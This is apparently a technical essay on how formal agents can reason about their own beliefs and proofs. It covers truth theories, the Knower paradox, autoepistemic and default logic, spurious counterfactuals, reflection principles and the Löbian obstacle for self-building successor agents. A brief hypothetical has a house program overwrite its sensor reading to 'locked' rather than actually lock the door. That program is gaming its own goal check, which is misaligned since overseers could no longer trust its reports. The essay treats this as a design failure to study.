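The axioms of FS hold from stage 1 on. If φ holds from some stage on, Tφ holds from the next stage on, so necessitation is safe. If Tφ holds from some stage on, φ holds from the stage before, so inferring φ from Tφ is safe too. A proof has only finitely many lines, so all of them hold from some stage on. Since 0 = 1 is false at every stage, FS does not prove it.

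The axiom Tφ → φ relates Tφ to φ at the same stage. The liar sentence λ alternates between true and false from one stage to the next, and the axiom fails for it at every stage where λ is false. The two rules relate only neighbouring stages, and they apply only to sentences whose truth value has stopped changing.

However, Vann McGee proved in 1985 that theories like FS are ω-inconsistent. His argument uses a sentence M which states that, for some n ≥ 1, TⁿM does not hold, where TⁿM is M with "it is true that" put in front of it n times.

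1. Suppose M is false. Then TⁿM holds for every n, and in particular TM holds.
2. Tⁿ⁺¹M also holds for every n, which means that each sentence TⁿM is true. By the axiom for "every number", the general statement "TⁿM holds for every n" is true as well.
3. That general statement is equivalent to ¬M, so ¬M is true. By the axiom for negation, TM does not hold, which contradicts step 1.
4. FS therefore proves M. By necessitation it also proves TM, TTM and so on, one for each n.

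FS proves that TⁿM fails for some n, even though it also proves TⁿM for each particular n. Theorems of FS that do not contain T are still true of the ordinary whole numbers, because the revision process changes only the meaning of T.

FS also shows that axiom K, axiom D and necessitation, which Ahrenbach's belief operator satisfies, are consistent with self-referential sentences, because the truth predicate of FS satisfies all three. The contradiction in his logics comes from Truth for K.

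Like FS, T′ has rules in both directions, but T′ proves every sentence. FS avoids this because it lacks axiom 4 for T, Tφ → TTφ. With that axiom, Löb's theorem would apply and FS would be inconsistent. In T′, □′φ means that φ has a proof by the theory's own rules, including the belief-to-knowledge rule, and arithmetic proves axiom 4 for any predicate defined this way. A designer can therefore omit axiom 4 if "I believe" is a new predicate governed only by the chosen axioms, but not if it means "I can derive" and the agent has a full description of its own rules.

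### What each way out costs

The designer can avoid the contradiction by applying the axioms only to certain sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that the principles behind Montague's and Thomason's theorems are consistent when applied only to "regular" sentences. In a regular sentence, K may apply to the name of a particular regular sentence but never to a variable. This excludes g, but also "Bill knows everything that Sue knows". Bolander objects that such an agent might as well use an operator. He instead draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to those it refers to, and counts a sentence as self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. He uses these graphs to find larger classes of sentences that are safe to reason about.

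We could also restrict necessitation. In 1960 John Myhill proposed applying it only to purely arithmetical sentences. This blocks line 6, since g contains K. Alexander objects that the restriction should depend on how the agent's theory derived a sentence, not on which symbols the sentence contains. Suppose we describe someone who reasons in Peano arithmetic and does not know that it is consistent. Our description includes the true sentence Con(PA) and the statement that the person does not know Con(PA). Since Con(PA) is purely arithmetical, Myhill's rule lets us infer that the person does know it.

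Alexander divides the axioms into global ones, which the agent fully accepts, and local ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. Necessitation applies only to sentences derived without local axioms. If Truth is local, line 5 of the Knower paradox depends on a local axiom, so line 6 does not follow. Alexander proves that Truth as a local axiom is consistent with Peano arithmetic, axiom K and axiom 4 as global axioms. In his model, the agent knows exactly what follows from the global axioms by logic and necessitation. Everything the agent knows is true, so Truth holds of the agent.

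The same model shows that the belief-to-knowledge rule adds nothing to what this agent can derive. If the agent derives Kφ from the global axioms, Kφ is true in the model, so φ also follows from those axioms. The drawback is that the agent does not know that its knowledge is true, although an outside observer can say so. Alexander and Pedersen show that this solution remains consistent with a broad class of further axioms about knowledge. They add that it requires giving up the usual possible-worlds models, in which an agent knows anything that holds at every world.

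Gorbow keeps necessitation without restriction and changes the Truth axiom instead. His system adds a knowledge predicate to FS and replaces Kφ → φ with Kφ → Tφ, "if I know φ, then φ is true". If the agent derives Kφ, it can infer Tφ, and then φ by the second rule of FS. The agent therefore has the belief-to-knowledge rule without the self-trust schema. In the Knower paradox, it can no longer suppose Kg and infer g, and it derives neither g nor Kg.

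Because the system contains FS, it is ω-inconsistent too. It also cannot include axiom 4 for g. With that axiom, if the agent knew g, it would know that it knows g, so "I know g" would be true. But g would also be true, and g is equivalent to "I do not know g", so the axiom for negation would give a contradiction. The agent could therefore conclude that it does not know g. Since this conclusion is equivalent to g, the agent would then know g by necessitation, contradicting that conclusion.

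## Beliefs supported only by themselves

The paradoxes above end in contradiction, so an agent can notice that something has gone wrong. But an agent's beliefs can also be consistent, and accurately reported, even if one of them is supported only by the fact that the agent holds it. Other beliefs have causes unrelated to whether they are true, or become true only because the agent acts on them.

### Moore's autoepistemic logic

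*Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore, 1985) introduced autoepistemic logic, which describes an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. Such an agent may draw a conclusion from the fact that it does not believe something, and withdraw the conclusion when it learns more. For example, the house program might have the single premise "If I do not believe that a guest is coming, I should lock the door." It has no reason to believe that a guest is coming, so it concludes that it does not believe this and that it should lock the door. If the owner later announces a guest, the program drops both conclusions.

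Moore defined which sets of beliefs such an agent may hold. Let A be the agent's premises and E a set of sentences. E is a stable expansion of A if it contains exactly the sentences that follow by propositional logic from:

- the premises in A,
- Bφ for every φ in E, and
- ¬Bφ for every φ that is not in E.

(Moore wrote L for the operator B.) Because E appears in its own definition, one cannot in general build it step by step from the premises. One has to guess E, add the corresponding statements about belief, and check that exactly E follows.

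Suppose the program's only premise is Bp → p, where p is "the door is locked". This is one axiom of the self-trust schema, and the program could have a good reason to accept it, such as that it forms beliefs about the door only from a reliable sensor. There are two guesses to check:

| Guess | Added statement about p | What the premise gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is not in E | ¬Bp | Nothing, because its antecedent is false | p does not follow, as guessed |
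| p is in E | Bp | p | p follows, as guessed |

Both guesses pass, so the premise has two stable expansions. In one, the program has no belief about whether the door is locked. In the other, it believes that the door is locked, and its only argument for this starts from the fact that it believes so. The sensor may be reliable, but the program has not read it. *Implementing Default and Autoepistemic Logics via the Logic of GK* (2014) calls such beliefs unfounded and self-justifying, and notes that logicians discovered only later that Moore's definition allows them.

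The belief-to-knowledge rule adds nothing to either expansion. If a consistent expansion contains Bφ, it must contain φ, since otherwise it would also contain ¬Bφ. The rule is therefore safe in the first sense even for the program with the unsupported belief. Checking whether each report "I believe φ" is accurate would not reveal the problem, because the program does believe that the door is locked.

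Accepting the whole self-trust schema, Bφ → φ for every φ, makes matters worse because the program can then support any belief consistent with the premises in the same circular way. The premise about the guest now has an additional expansion in which the program believes for no reason that a guest is coming, and does not conclude that it should lock the door. If only beliefs shared by all the expansions count as conclusions, "I should lock the door" is no longer a conclusion. Konolige notes that in general the logic collapses into ordinary S5, so the agent can no longer draw conclusions from what it does not believe.

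The rule would cause the same problem if the program could apply it to the added statements. The program would guess that it believes p, infer p by the rule, and then treat its new belief in p as confirming the guess. The clause "with no open assumptions" prevents this, as long as the program tracks which statements about its beliefs it has derived and which it has only guessed.

### Konolige's ideally grounded beliefs

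In 1992 Konolige proposed a stricter condition. His agent may assume in advance that it lacks a belief, but never that it has one. Let T be its belief set and let T₀ contain the sentences in T that are only about the world, without B. T is ideally grounded in A if it satisfies the equation

T = {φ : A together with ¬BT₀ proves φ},

where ¬BT₀ contains ¬Bψ for every sentence ψ about the world that is not in T₀.

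With the earlier premise Bp → p, the equation holds only when T leaves out the unsupported belief p. If p is in T, the agent has no assumption about p. It would need Bp to use the premise, and it can get Bp only by first deriving p, so p does not follow and the equation fails. If p is not in T, the agent assumes ¬Bp, p still does not follow, and the equation holds.

The agent can derive a positive assumption, Bφ, when it needs it, because necessitation gives Bφ once the agent has derived φ. It has no similar way to derive ¬Bφ. It would have to check everything it could ever derive, including whatever it could derive from ¬Bφ itself. Konolige therefore lets the agent assume ¬Bφ and check afterwards that it has not derived φ.

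He also proved that an ideally grounded set is always minimal. In outline:

1. Suppose another set U contains the premises, reports all its own beliefs and missing beliefs correctly, and contains fewer sentences about the world than T.
2. Every sentence about the world that is missing from T is also missing from U. So U contains all the assumptions ¬Bψ that T used.
3. The agent's rules are correct for any such set, so U also contains everything that follows from those assumptions and the premises.
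4. U therefore contains all of T's sentences about the world, which contradicts step 1.

Minimality also rules out a simpler kind of unsupported belief. If the agent's only premise is "p or q", it could otherwise believe p for no reason and still report all its beliefs correctly.

The agent keeps all its knowledge of its own beliefs. For every sentence about the world, it ends up with either Bφ or ¬Bφ. Necessitation and axiom K are enough to extend this to every sentence, including those about beliefs. Konolige also allows axioms 4 and 5, and adding D changes nothing. He recommends the full logic KD45 for an ideal agent, though he thinks a designer's choice among these axioms would rarely matter in practice.

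Axiom 5 becomes dangerous if the agent may also assume that it lacks beliefs about its own beliefs. One such assumption is ¬B¬Bp, "I do not believe that I do not believe p". By axiom 5, an agent that did not believe p would believe that it did not, so ¬B¬Bp implies Bp. With the premise Bp → p, the agent can then infer p, which makes the belief circular again. Several earlier logics allowed such assumptions. Konolige rules them out by letting the agent assume only that it lacks beliefs about the world.

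### What counts as support

A designer can also prevent circular beliefs by controlling the order in which the agent derives its beliefs. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, a rule may have the form "if α has been derived, and β is consistent with what I believe, infer γ." *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) defines the logic's belief sets in stages. Stage 0 contains the premises, and each later stage adds what follows from the stage before. The rule "if p has been derived, infer p" can never add a belief, because it applies only if p is already present at an earlier stage.

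Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011) argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter's logic captures Moore's intentions better than Moore's own logic does. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* keeps Moore's language but interprets it so that no belief can depend on itself.

The two approaches give different results for some arguments. Suppose the agent accepts both "if I believe p, then p" and "if I do not believe p, then p". Konolige's agent concludes p, since p is true in either case. Default logic does not allow this argument because neither rule can be applied first. The first requires p already, and the second stops applying as soon as p is present. Konolige's answer seems better if the premises are true, because the argument by cases is valid and doesn't assume that the agent believes p.

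Gelfond's *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (1987) restricts the premises instead. The designer divides them into levels, and a premise may mention a belief only if lower levels have already settled what that belief is about. Bp → p breaks this condition because it uses the belief that p to settle p. Gelfond proved that a consistent set of premises arranged in this way has exactly one stable expansion. The levels work much like the numbers on uses of the rule in Nuprl.

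Neither groundedness nor minimality makes the belief-to-knowledge rule reliable. In an example from Konolige, an agent believes that the copier is broken, and also that if it does not believe that the repairman has arrived, the copier is working. By contraposition, it derives "I believe that the repairman has arrived". It has no argument that he has arrived, so it has derived a report of a belief that it does not have. These premises have no stable expansion and no ideally grounded belief set. Konolige shows that adding "if I believe that the repairman has arrived, he has" solves the formal problem. The agent then argues, in his words, "I believe that p, therefore p must be the case."

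The rule would also let the agent make this step. The new belief isn't circular, because the agent derived the report from its premises rather than assuming it. But the only fact about the world supporting it is that the copier is broken, which is hardly evidence that anyone has come to fix it. Konolige concludes that Bp → p is a claim about how the agent's beliefs relate to the world, not a law of introspection. A designer should add it only for sentences where there is a reason to think it true.

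### The pill

In the copier example, a faulty premise produced the belief. An agent can also produce a belief on purpose, as Goetz discusses in the blog post *backchaining causes wishful thinking*. A backchaining planner starts from its goal, looks for an action that would achieve it, and then looks for ways to meet that action's preconditions. Goetz suggests that people draw inferences with the same mechanism, treating "believe φ" as one more action in a plan. His first draft went further and described the final goal of any plan as the belief that some state X holds.

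A commenter, Yvain, asked whether Goetz would then be indifferent between saving the world and taking a pill that made him believe he had saved it. Goetz agreed that the draft was wrong and deleted the paragraph. In his reply, he compared two ways a planner could represent the pill's effect, as X or as "I believe X".

The first is a false description of the pill. The second is correct, though Goetz points out that it can look wrong, because someone who swallows the pill thinks "the world is safe" rather than "I believe that the world is safe". But a planner describes the future as an outside observer would, and an observer would report only that she believes it. The planner should therefore list "I believe X" as the pill's effect and accept a plan only if the simulated future contains X itself.

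The belief-to-knowledge rule removes this difference if the planner can use it inside the simulation:

| Listed effect of the pill | Rule used in the simulation? | What the simulated future contains | Does the planner take the pill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | X | Yes, because it has the wrong facts about the pill |
| I believe X | No | "I believe X", but not X | No |
| I believe X | Yes | "I believe X", and then X | Yes, although it has the right facts |

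In the house, the program's goal might be a locked door. It can run the motor that turns the bolt, or it can overwrite the sensor reading with "locked", which makes it believe the door is locked. It knows exactly what each action does. If it can use the rule in its simulations, both plans appear to achieve the goal, and a planner that prefers easier plans will overwrite the reading.

This is a more harmful form of the earlier mistake with the hall camera. The planner applies the rule while supposing that it takes the pill, and so proves "if I take the pill, then X", which is the false description in the first row. A program therefore needs to enforce the clause about open assumptions in its planner as well as in its deduction engine.

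Keeping the clause does not help once the agent has taken the pill, because X is then in its knowledge base, all its reports are accurate, and the rule adds nothing. The rule could even give the agent a belief that a dud pill failed to produce. If the agent remembers taking the pill and expects it to work, it derives "I believe X" with no open assumptions, and the rule then adds X. Philosophers use a similar drug as a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should defer to their own future opinions.

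Goetz proposed more broadly that people think wishfully because a one-sided search works well for planning. A planner usually needs to find only one way to meet an action's preconditions, and soon notices if the action fails. A belief can also seem justified once a person finds one reason for it, but they may never discover that it is false. If five such steps each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about an 8% chance. Goetz had no way to test the idea in humans. He had once written a program that used a single engine for planning and inference, but it did both too poorly to support any conclusion.

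### A car that proves the wrong thing

Overwriting the sensor leaves the door unlocked, so the resulting belief is false. A belief can also cause the agent to make it true, and the following example shows how such a belief can still lead to a bad decision.

A self-driving car can take a fast route, which arrives at 1pm, or a slow route, which arrives at 2pm. Its goal is to arrive as early as possible. It has an accurate description of the roads and of its own program, which works as follows:

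1. List the possible arrival times, here 1pm, 2pm and 3pm.
2. Write down every sentence of the form "if I take the fast route, I arrive at x, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at y". There are nine. Shuffle them.
3. Go through the sentences in order, searching for a proof of each one that is no longer than a million characters.
4. On finding a proof, stop and take the route that the proved sentence pairs with the earlier time.

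Suppose the shuffle puts this sentence first: "If I take the fast route, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2pm." Call it S. The car can reason about S as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof within the limit.
2. Since S comes first, the car finds that proof before it considers any other sentence. S pairs the slow route with the earlier time, so the car takes the slow route.
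3. According to the road description, it arrives at 2pm. The second half of S is true.
4. The car does not take the fast route, so the first half of S has a false antecedent and counts as true as well.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof within the limit, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove step 5 can prove S. The car finds the proof of S, takes the slow route and arrives an hour late.

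The car has made no logical error. S is a material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false, and the car did not take the fast route. Every other material conditional that begins "If I take the fast route" is true for the same reason. S therefore gives the car no information about what *would* happen if it took the fast route, which is what the car needed to know. This makes S safe in the second sense but unsafe in the third.

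Different sentences in first place would have different effects. Three of the nine give both routes the same time, and the procedure does not settle what to do then. The other six are:

| Fast route arrives at | Slow route arrives at | Route the car takes if it proves this | Would the sentence then be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1pm | 2pm | Fast | Yes |
| 1pm | 3pm | Fast | Yes |
| 2pm | 3pm | Fast | No, it arrives at 1pm |
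| 3pm | 2pm | Slow | Yes |
| 2pm | 1pm | Slow | No, it arrives at 2pm |
| 3pm | 1pm | Slow | No, it arrives at 2pm |

Löb's argument works for the three sentences marked "yes". Two of them lead to the car taking the fast route, but one of those two incorrectly pairs the slow route with 3pm. So even when the car chooses well, it may do so for a bad reason, and its choice depends on the shuffle. But self-fulfilling proofs are not always harmful. Two copies of FairBot cooperate for the same reason that the car takes the slow route, and both benefit.

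The car example is a version of the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and can take the $5 because it has proved "if I take the $10, I get $0". *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* calls these misleading conditionals "spurious counterfactuals".

The car never uses the belief-to-knowledge rule, so removing that rule would not prevent the problem. The car also does not accept the self-trust schema. It proves only one instance of the form "if S is provable, S is true", using an accurate description of its own program. Given the similar premise Bp → p, the agent may believe p under Moore's definition but not under Konolige's. Arithmetic leaves no such choice, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of S.

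Reasoning with probabilities does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose the car is almost certain that it will take the slow route, and thinks it would take the fast one only if a fault had damaged its circuits. A damaged car would probably crash, so the car estimates that the fast route is dangerous and avoids it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents that use logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market of traders. A trader can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent avoids the action because of this bet, nothing tests the bet, and the trader can repeat it without losing money.

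### Disputes about the car

In the original version of the example, the car's third step was to search for a proof that a sentence was *consistent* with its model of the world. A commenter objected that a system which accepts sentences on this basis is unsound. A theory like PA leaves some sentence G undecided, so G and its negation are both consistent with the theory, but they cannot both be true. The commenter added that the search could never succeed. A proof that a sentence is consistent with a theory would also prove that the theory itself is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a theory like PA cannot prove its own consistency.

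Both objections were correct. In the revised version, the car searches for a proof of the sentence itself, as described above. This also removes any need for a rule that leads from "S is provable" to S. The car's reasoning uses only true statements about roads and about its own program. The commenter agreed that this was an improvement but still found it unclear how the car reasons about itself. The argument needs the statement "I would find a proof of S in that situation", which is different from "S has a proof".

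*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* develops this objection for the agent that chooses between banknotes. The agent must prove "if S is provable, I will take the $5". But it stops at the first proof it finds, which could be of another sentence that favours the $10. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no conflicting proof comes first, which seems to require proving its own system consistent. A designer could make the agent search only for a proof of S, but then it could never take the $10, and its failure to take it would not be surprising.

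This is a good objection to loose statements of the problem, and it applies to the car whenever S is not first in the list. It doesn't apply when S is first, because the car finishes its search for a proof of S before it looks at anything else. Another design avoids the difficulty altogether. The agent takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if it proves any sentence according to which the $5 is worth more. Every proof that ends this search leads to the same choice, so the order of the proofs doesn't matter. The agent takes the $5 if it can search for long enough.

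The same commenter pointed out that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas the car searches only for proofs of up to a million characters. Critch's bounded version of the theorem applies when the length limit is large enough, but nobody has worked out whether a million characters is enough for this car.

Other commenters doubted that the example matters. One called it simply a programming error, because the programmers wrote a material conditional where they meant "if I did this, that would happen". That seems right, but the programmers would still need an exact account of what would happen if the car did something that its own program, correctly described, rules out. A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* similarly treats the problem as a test that designers can apply to a decision procedure, rather than a failure that every agent will have.

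### Self-defeating beliefs

Some beliefs make themselves false. Suppose the house program turns on the bedroom heating exactly when it believes the room will be cold tonight. If it believes this, the room will be warm, and if it does not, the room will be cold. "The room will be cold" (p) is therefore true exactly when the program does not believe it, like the self-referential sentences in the Knower paradox. With these facts as premises, the program has no consistent stable expansion. Gelfond shows that half of them, the premise ¬Bp → p, is enough to cause this. If p is not in the belief set, the program gets ¬Bp and therefore p. If p is in the set, the program gets Bp, which leaves p without support. If the program finds a cold forecast in its log and correctly derives "I believe the room will be cold", the belief-to-knowledge rule stores the forecast as settled. The program turns on the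 heating, the forecast becomes false, and the stored entry keeps the heating on all night. A designer can avoid this by having the program store "the room will be cold unless I heat it", which remains true whatever the program does.

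## Ways to act on one's own reasoning without the rule

The heating program went wrong because it stored a forecast as a settled premise, when it only needed to decide whether to turn on the heating. A designer can separate acting on a conclusion from storing it as a premise. The program could act on "φ has a proof" without adding φ to its knowledge base, as long as it has some other justification for doing so. This matters most when a program hands over to a successor, because it must then rely on proofs that nobody has written yet.

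### Knowing that a proof exists

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may take an action only once it has proved a certain sentence. Suppose the house program reasons in a theory T that contains PA, and may run a heating schedule only after proving φ, "This schedule never overloads the boiler." Weaver's paradoxes then give four situations in which the program seems to know enough but has not met the condition:

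1. The program builds an assistant that also reasons in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ.
2. The program has a short proof that φ has a proof, but the proof of φ itself is too long to write out, as with Solovay's sentence.
3. φ has the form "At every minute n, the load is below the limit." The program proves that for every n, the statement about minute n has a proof, but it cannot prove the general statement.
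4. The program proves "φ, or φ has a proof", but cannot prove either half.

In the first case, the program can ask the assistant for the proof and check it line by line. It knows in advance that the check will succeed, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer φ from "φ has a proof in T".

A simple remedy for the first two cases is to let the program also act when it has proved "φ has a proof in T". The program still cannot use φ as a premise. If T is Σ1-sound, the program will act only on sentences that T proves.

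The third case is harder, because "every φ(n) has a proof" is a different statement from "'every φ(n) is true' has a proof". No consistent theory of this kind can always infer that every φ(n) is true from the fact that every φ(n) has a proof. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can show that, for every n, φ(n) has a proof. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, T can prove φ(n) by a finite check. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). A theory that could always make the inference would therefore prove its own consistency. The fourth case also remains a problem, because the new condition accepts either half of the disjunction but not the disjunction itself.

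Weaver considers letting the program delete every "has a proof" from a sentence before deciding whether it permits an action. This fails because deletion can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, PA proves "If PA proves that it is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is a version of Gödel's second theorem. After deletion this becomes "If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Trusting an earlier theory

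One solution is to give the program an arithmetical reflection principle, a set of axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, defines two forms:

- Local reflection contains □φ → φ for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection contains ∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x)) for each formula φ(x) about an arbitrary number x.

In both, □ means provability in T, without the new axioms. Local reflection lets the program derive φ in the first, second and fourth cases. In the third case, local reflection gives the program the statement about any particular minute, but the program needs uniform reflection to get from "every φ(n) has a proof" to "every φ(n) is true".

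The designer can then repeat this step through the ordinals, as with PA₁, PA₂ and so on. T₀ is T, each Tₙ₊₁ adds reflection for Tₙ, and T_ω combines all the finite stages. The theory at each stage proves reflection for the earlier stages but, by Löb's theorem, cannot prove reflection for itself unless it is inconsistent.

Alan Turing studied such sequences using consistency statements instead of reflection, and Solomon Feferman extended the work to local and uniform reflection. Frittaion reports that repeatedly adding either consistency statements or local reflection to PA eventually makes provable exactly the sentences that follow from PA and all the true Π1 sentences. These are the 1-provable sentences. Repeatedly adding uniform reflection eventually makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable.

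A program can use an infinite stage only if it has a finite description of the sequence leading up to it, and choosing the right description can be as hard as finding the truth in question. So this result does not by itself give us a program that can learn any arithmetical truth by trusting itself often enough. Turing's construction for Goldbach's conjecture shows why. It describes a sequence that continues as usual at step n if no even number up to n breaks the conjecture. Otherwise, it inserts a theory stating that the whole sequence is consistent. If the conjecture were false, the sequence would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The stage after the sequence has an axiom stating that the sequence is consistent, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

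The proof is short, but it should not convince anyone who doubts the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the description does not define a proper sequence and the last theory is inconsistent. The program would therefore have to verify the conjecture before it could verify that the description defines a proper sequence.

### Three programs in a row

Reflection for an earlier theory is enough when the program uses an assistant with a weaker theory, but it causes trouble when the program builds a successor like itself. *Tiling Agents*, by markovial and Bagiński, uses the term "tiling" for agents creating similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed the problem in 2013.

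Suppose each program takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve a goal G, such as keeping the house warm without overloading the boiler. The first program considers switching on a second one. It knows that the second will act only on a proof, but not which action it will choose. It can argue as follows:

1. The second program will take some action a.
2. Before it does, it will have proved "If I take action a, G is achieved."
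3. Whatever the second program's theory proves is true.
4. So G will be achieved.

Step 3 is reflection for the second program's theory. If both programs reason in the same theory, the first would need that theory to prove reflection for itself. Löb's theorem rules this out, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The first program can avoid it by giving its successor a weaker theory, but then the theories get weaker with each generation:

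| Program | Reasons in | Theories in the sequence whose unseen proofs it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | None |

If T₀ is PA, the third program can still approve a successor that uses only a fixed finite part of PA's axioms, because PA proves reflection for each such part. It cannot approve one that uses all of PA. It also cannot reach some conclusions that its predecessors could. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not. If the safety of a heating schedule depended on T₀'s consistency, the first two programs could run the schedule but the third could not.

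Starting higher in the sequence only postpones the loss. A program that reasons in T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors before the theory is down to T₀. A program that reasons in T_ω can have any finite number of generations, but it must give its immediate successor a particular Tₙ, which allows at most n more. Starting from any later stage also allows only finitely many generations, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

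The obstacle concerns only proofs that the program has not seen. If it could simulate its successor and inspect the proof behind each action, it could check the proofs one at a time and would need no general axiom. But a program usually builds a successor to find plans that it cannot find itself. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot predict in detail what a much more intelligent being will do.

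One repair Weaver mentions is to let the second program prove theorems but not act. The first program then treats each reported proof as it would an assistant's, and acts on it under its own licence. Nothing gets weaker along the chain, because only one program acts. The drawback is that the first program must stay in charge of every action. A program that rewrites itself might therefore have to leave the part of its code that controls its actions unchanged.

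### Changing what counts as a proof

Perhaps the designer could instead find a theory that proves its own consistency. *Proving Unprovability* (Whittle, 2017) describes a way to build consistency into the definition of a proof. In the new system, PA\*, a PA proof of φ counts only if PA has no proof of φ's negation that is as short or shorter. If PA is consistent, PA\* proves the same sentences as PA. PA\* can also prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, because the definition rules this out.

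Whittle considers this trivial, because the same change would make any system consistent, even Gottlob Frege's theory of sets, whose axioms contradict each other. The real question is whether PA\* would still be consistent without the built-in check, and this can't be settled in PA\* any more than in PA. A proof of consistency would also be of little help to the house program, which needs a guarantee that its successor's conclusions are true, because consistent conclusions can all be wrong.

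Whittle adds a new predicate to a theory, meant to express "provable in this theory, including the axioms for this predicate". He models it on the truth predicates that philosophers designed to handle the liar sentence. Gödel's second theorem applies only to predicates that meet the derivability conditions, and Whittle argues that a theory about its own provability can reasonably give up some of those conditions. Such a theory can prove its own consistency when consistency is stated with the new predicate. If the theory is consistent, it still cannot prove the older statement of consistency, which uses code numbers, so it cannot prove that the new predicate and the older provability predicate agree even about 0 = 1.

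### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver also adds a predicate, but his does not mean "provable in this theory". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In mathematics, this is a proof in the informal sense of a completely convincing argument, which need not belong to any particular formal system. Let Aφ mean "φ is assertible" (Weaver writes □). He assumes the following axioms:

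| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| A(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (Aφ ∨ Aψ) | "φ or ψ" is assertible exactly when one of them is |
| A(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (Aφ ∧ Aψ) | "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both are |
| ∃n Aφ(n) → A(∃n φ(n)) | If some φ(n) is assertible, so is "some φ(n) is true" |
| A(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n Aφ(n) | "Every φ(n) is true" is assertible exactly when every φ(n) is |
| A(φ → ψ) → (Aφ → Aψ) | What follows by an assertible conditional from something assertible is assertible |
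| φ → Aφ | Capture: if φ, then φ is assertible |

Capture is necessitation turned into an axiom, and it would be far too strong for ordinary belief. Weaver defends it by reading "if φ" constructively, as "given a proof of φ". Since anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, a proof of φ also shows that φ is provable.

He leaves out the opposite principle, Aφ → φ, which is the self-trust schema for A and which he calls release. Assuming release would mean asserting that all proofs are valid, including those that use release itself, which he considers circular. For a similar reason, he does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences that contain A. The justifications of two sentences might depend on each other, leaving the status of both unsettled.

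These two omissions keep the liar paradox from producing a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, then L is not assertible, but capture implies that it is. So L is false, and by capture "not L" is assertible. Release would let the agent also prove L, by the argument of the Knower paradox. Without it, the agent can only conclude that if L were assertible, a contradiction would be too.

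Weaver then takes a theory S, such as PA, and forms a larger theory S⁺. It contains the axioms of S, the axioms for A, and one more axiom, the jump axiom, which states that all of these axioms are assertible. His Theorem 3.1 is that S⁺ proves two things about itself: every theorem of S⁺ is assertible, and the consistency of S⁺ is assertible. In outline:

1. The jump axiom makes all the other axioms assertible, and capture makes the jump axiom itself assertible.
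2. Each further line of a proof follows from earlier lines. If those are assertible, so is the new line, by the axioms for conditionals and for "every".
3. So every theorem of S⁺ is assertible.
4. For every number n, S⁺ proves that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" has a proof, by the argument from the third boiler case.
5. By step 3, each of these statements is assertible. By the axiom for "every", so is "No number codes a proof of 0 = 1", which is the consistency of S⁺.

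This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because S⁺ proves only that its theorems are assertible. It would need release to infer that they are true.

To let the agent act, Weaver adds the box rule: whenever a sentence φ permits an action, Aφ permits it too. This is a rule about actions, so the agent never adds φ to its knowledge base. In the first two boiler cases, the program knows that φ has a proof, so φ is assertible and the program may run the schedule. In the third, every φ(n) has a proof, so every φ(n) is assertible, and therefore "every φ(n) is true" is assertible. In the fourth, φ is assertible by capture if the first half holds and by Theorem 3.1 if the second does.

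The rule is not too permissive. "If PA proves its own consistency, PA proves 0 = 1" still does not permit what "If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" would permit. The program can infer "is assertible" from "has a proof", but not the reverse, and it cannot infer "'if φ then ψ' is assertible" from "if φ is assertible, ψ is assertible".

In earlier papers, Weaver included release, a rule for inferring φ from a derived Aφ. This is the belief-to-knowledge rule with A in place of B. He drops it here because it complicates Theorem 3.1. If a proof of φ used the rule k times, S⁺ would prove only the statement with "It is assertible that" written k + 1 times in front of φ.

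### When 0 = 1 is assertible

Whether acting on Aφ is safe depends on the theory S, and Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, S⁺ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. Nor does it prove that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on.

He warns that consistency alone does not guarantee this. Let S be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but has the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. Since S⁺ contains PA, it proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in S⁺. It then proves, by Theorem 3.1, that 0 = 1 is assertible. S⁺ is still consistent, because all the axioms for A hold if every sentence is interpreted as assertible.

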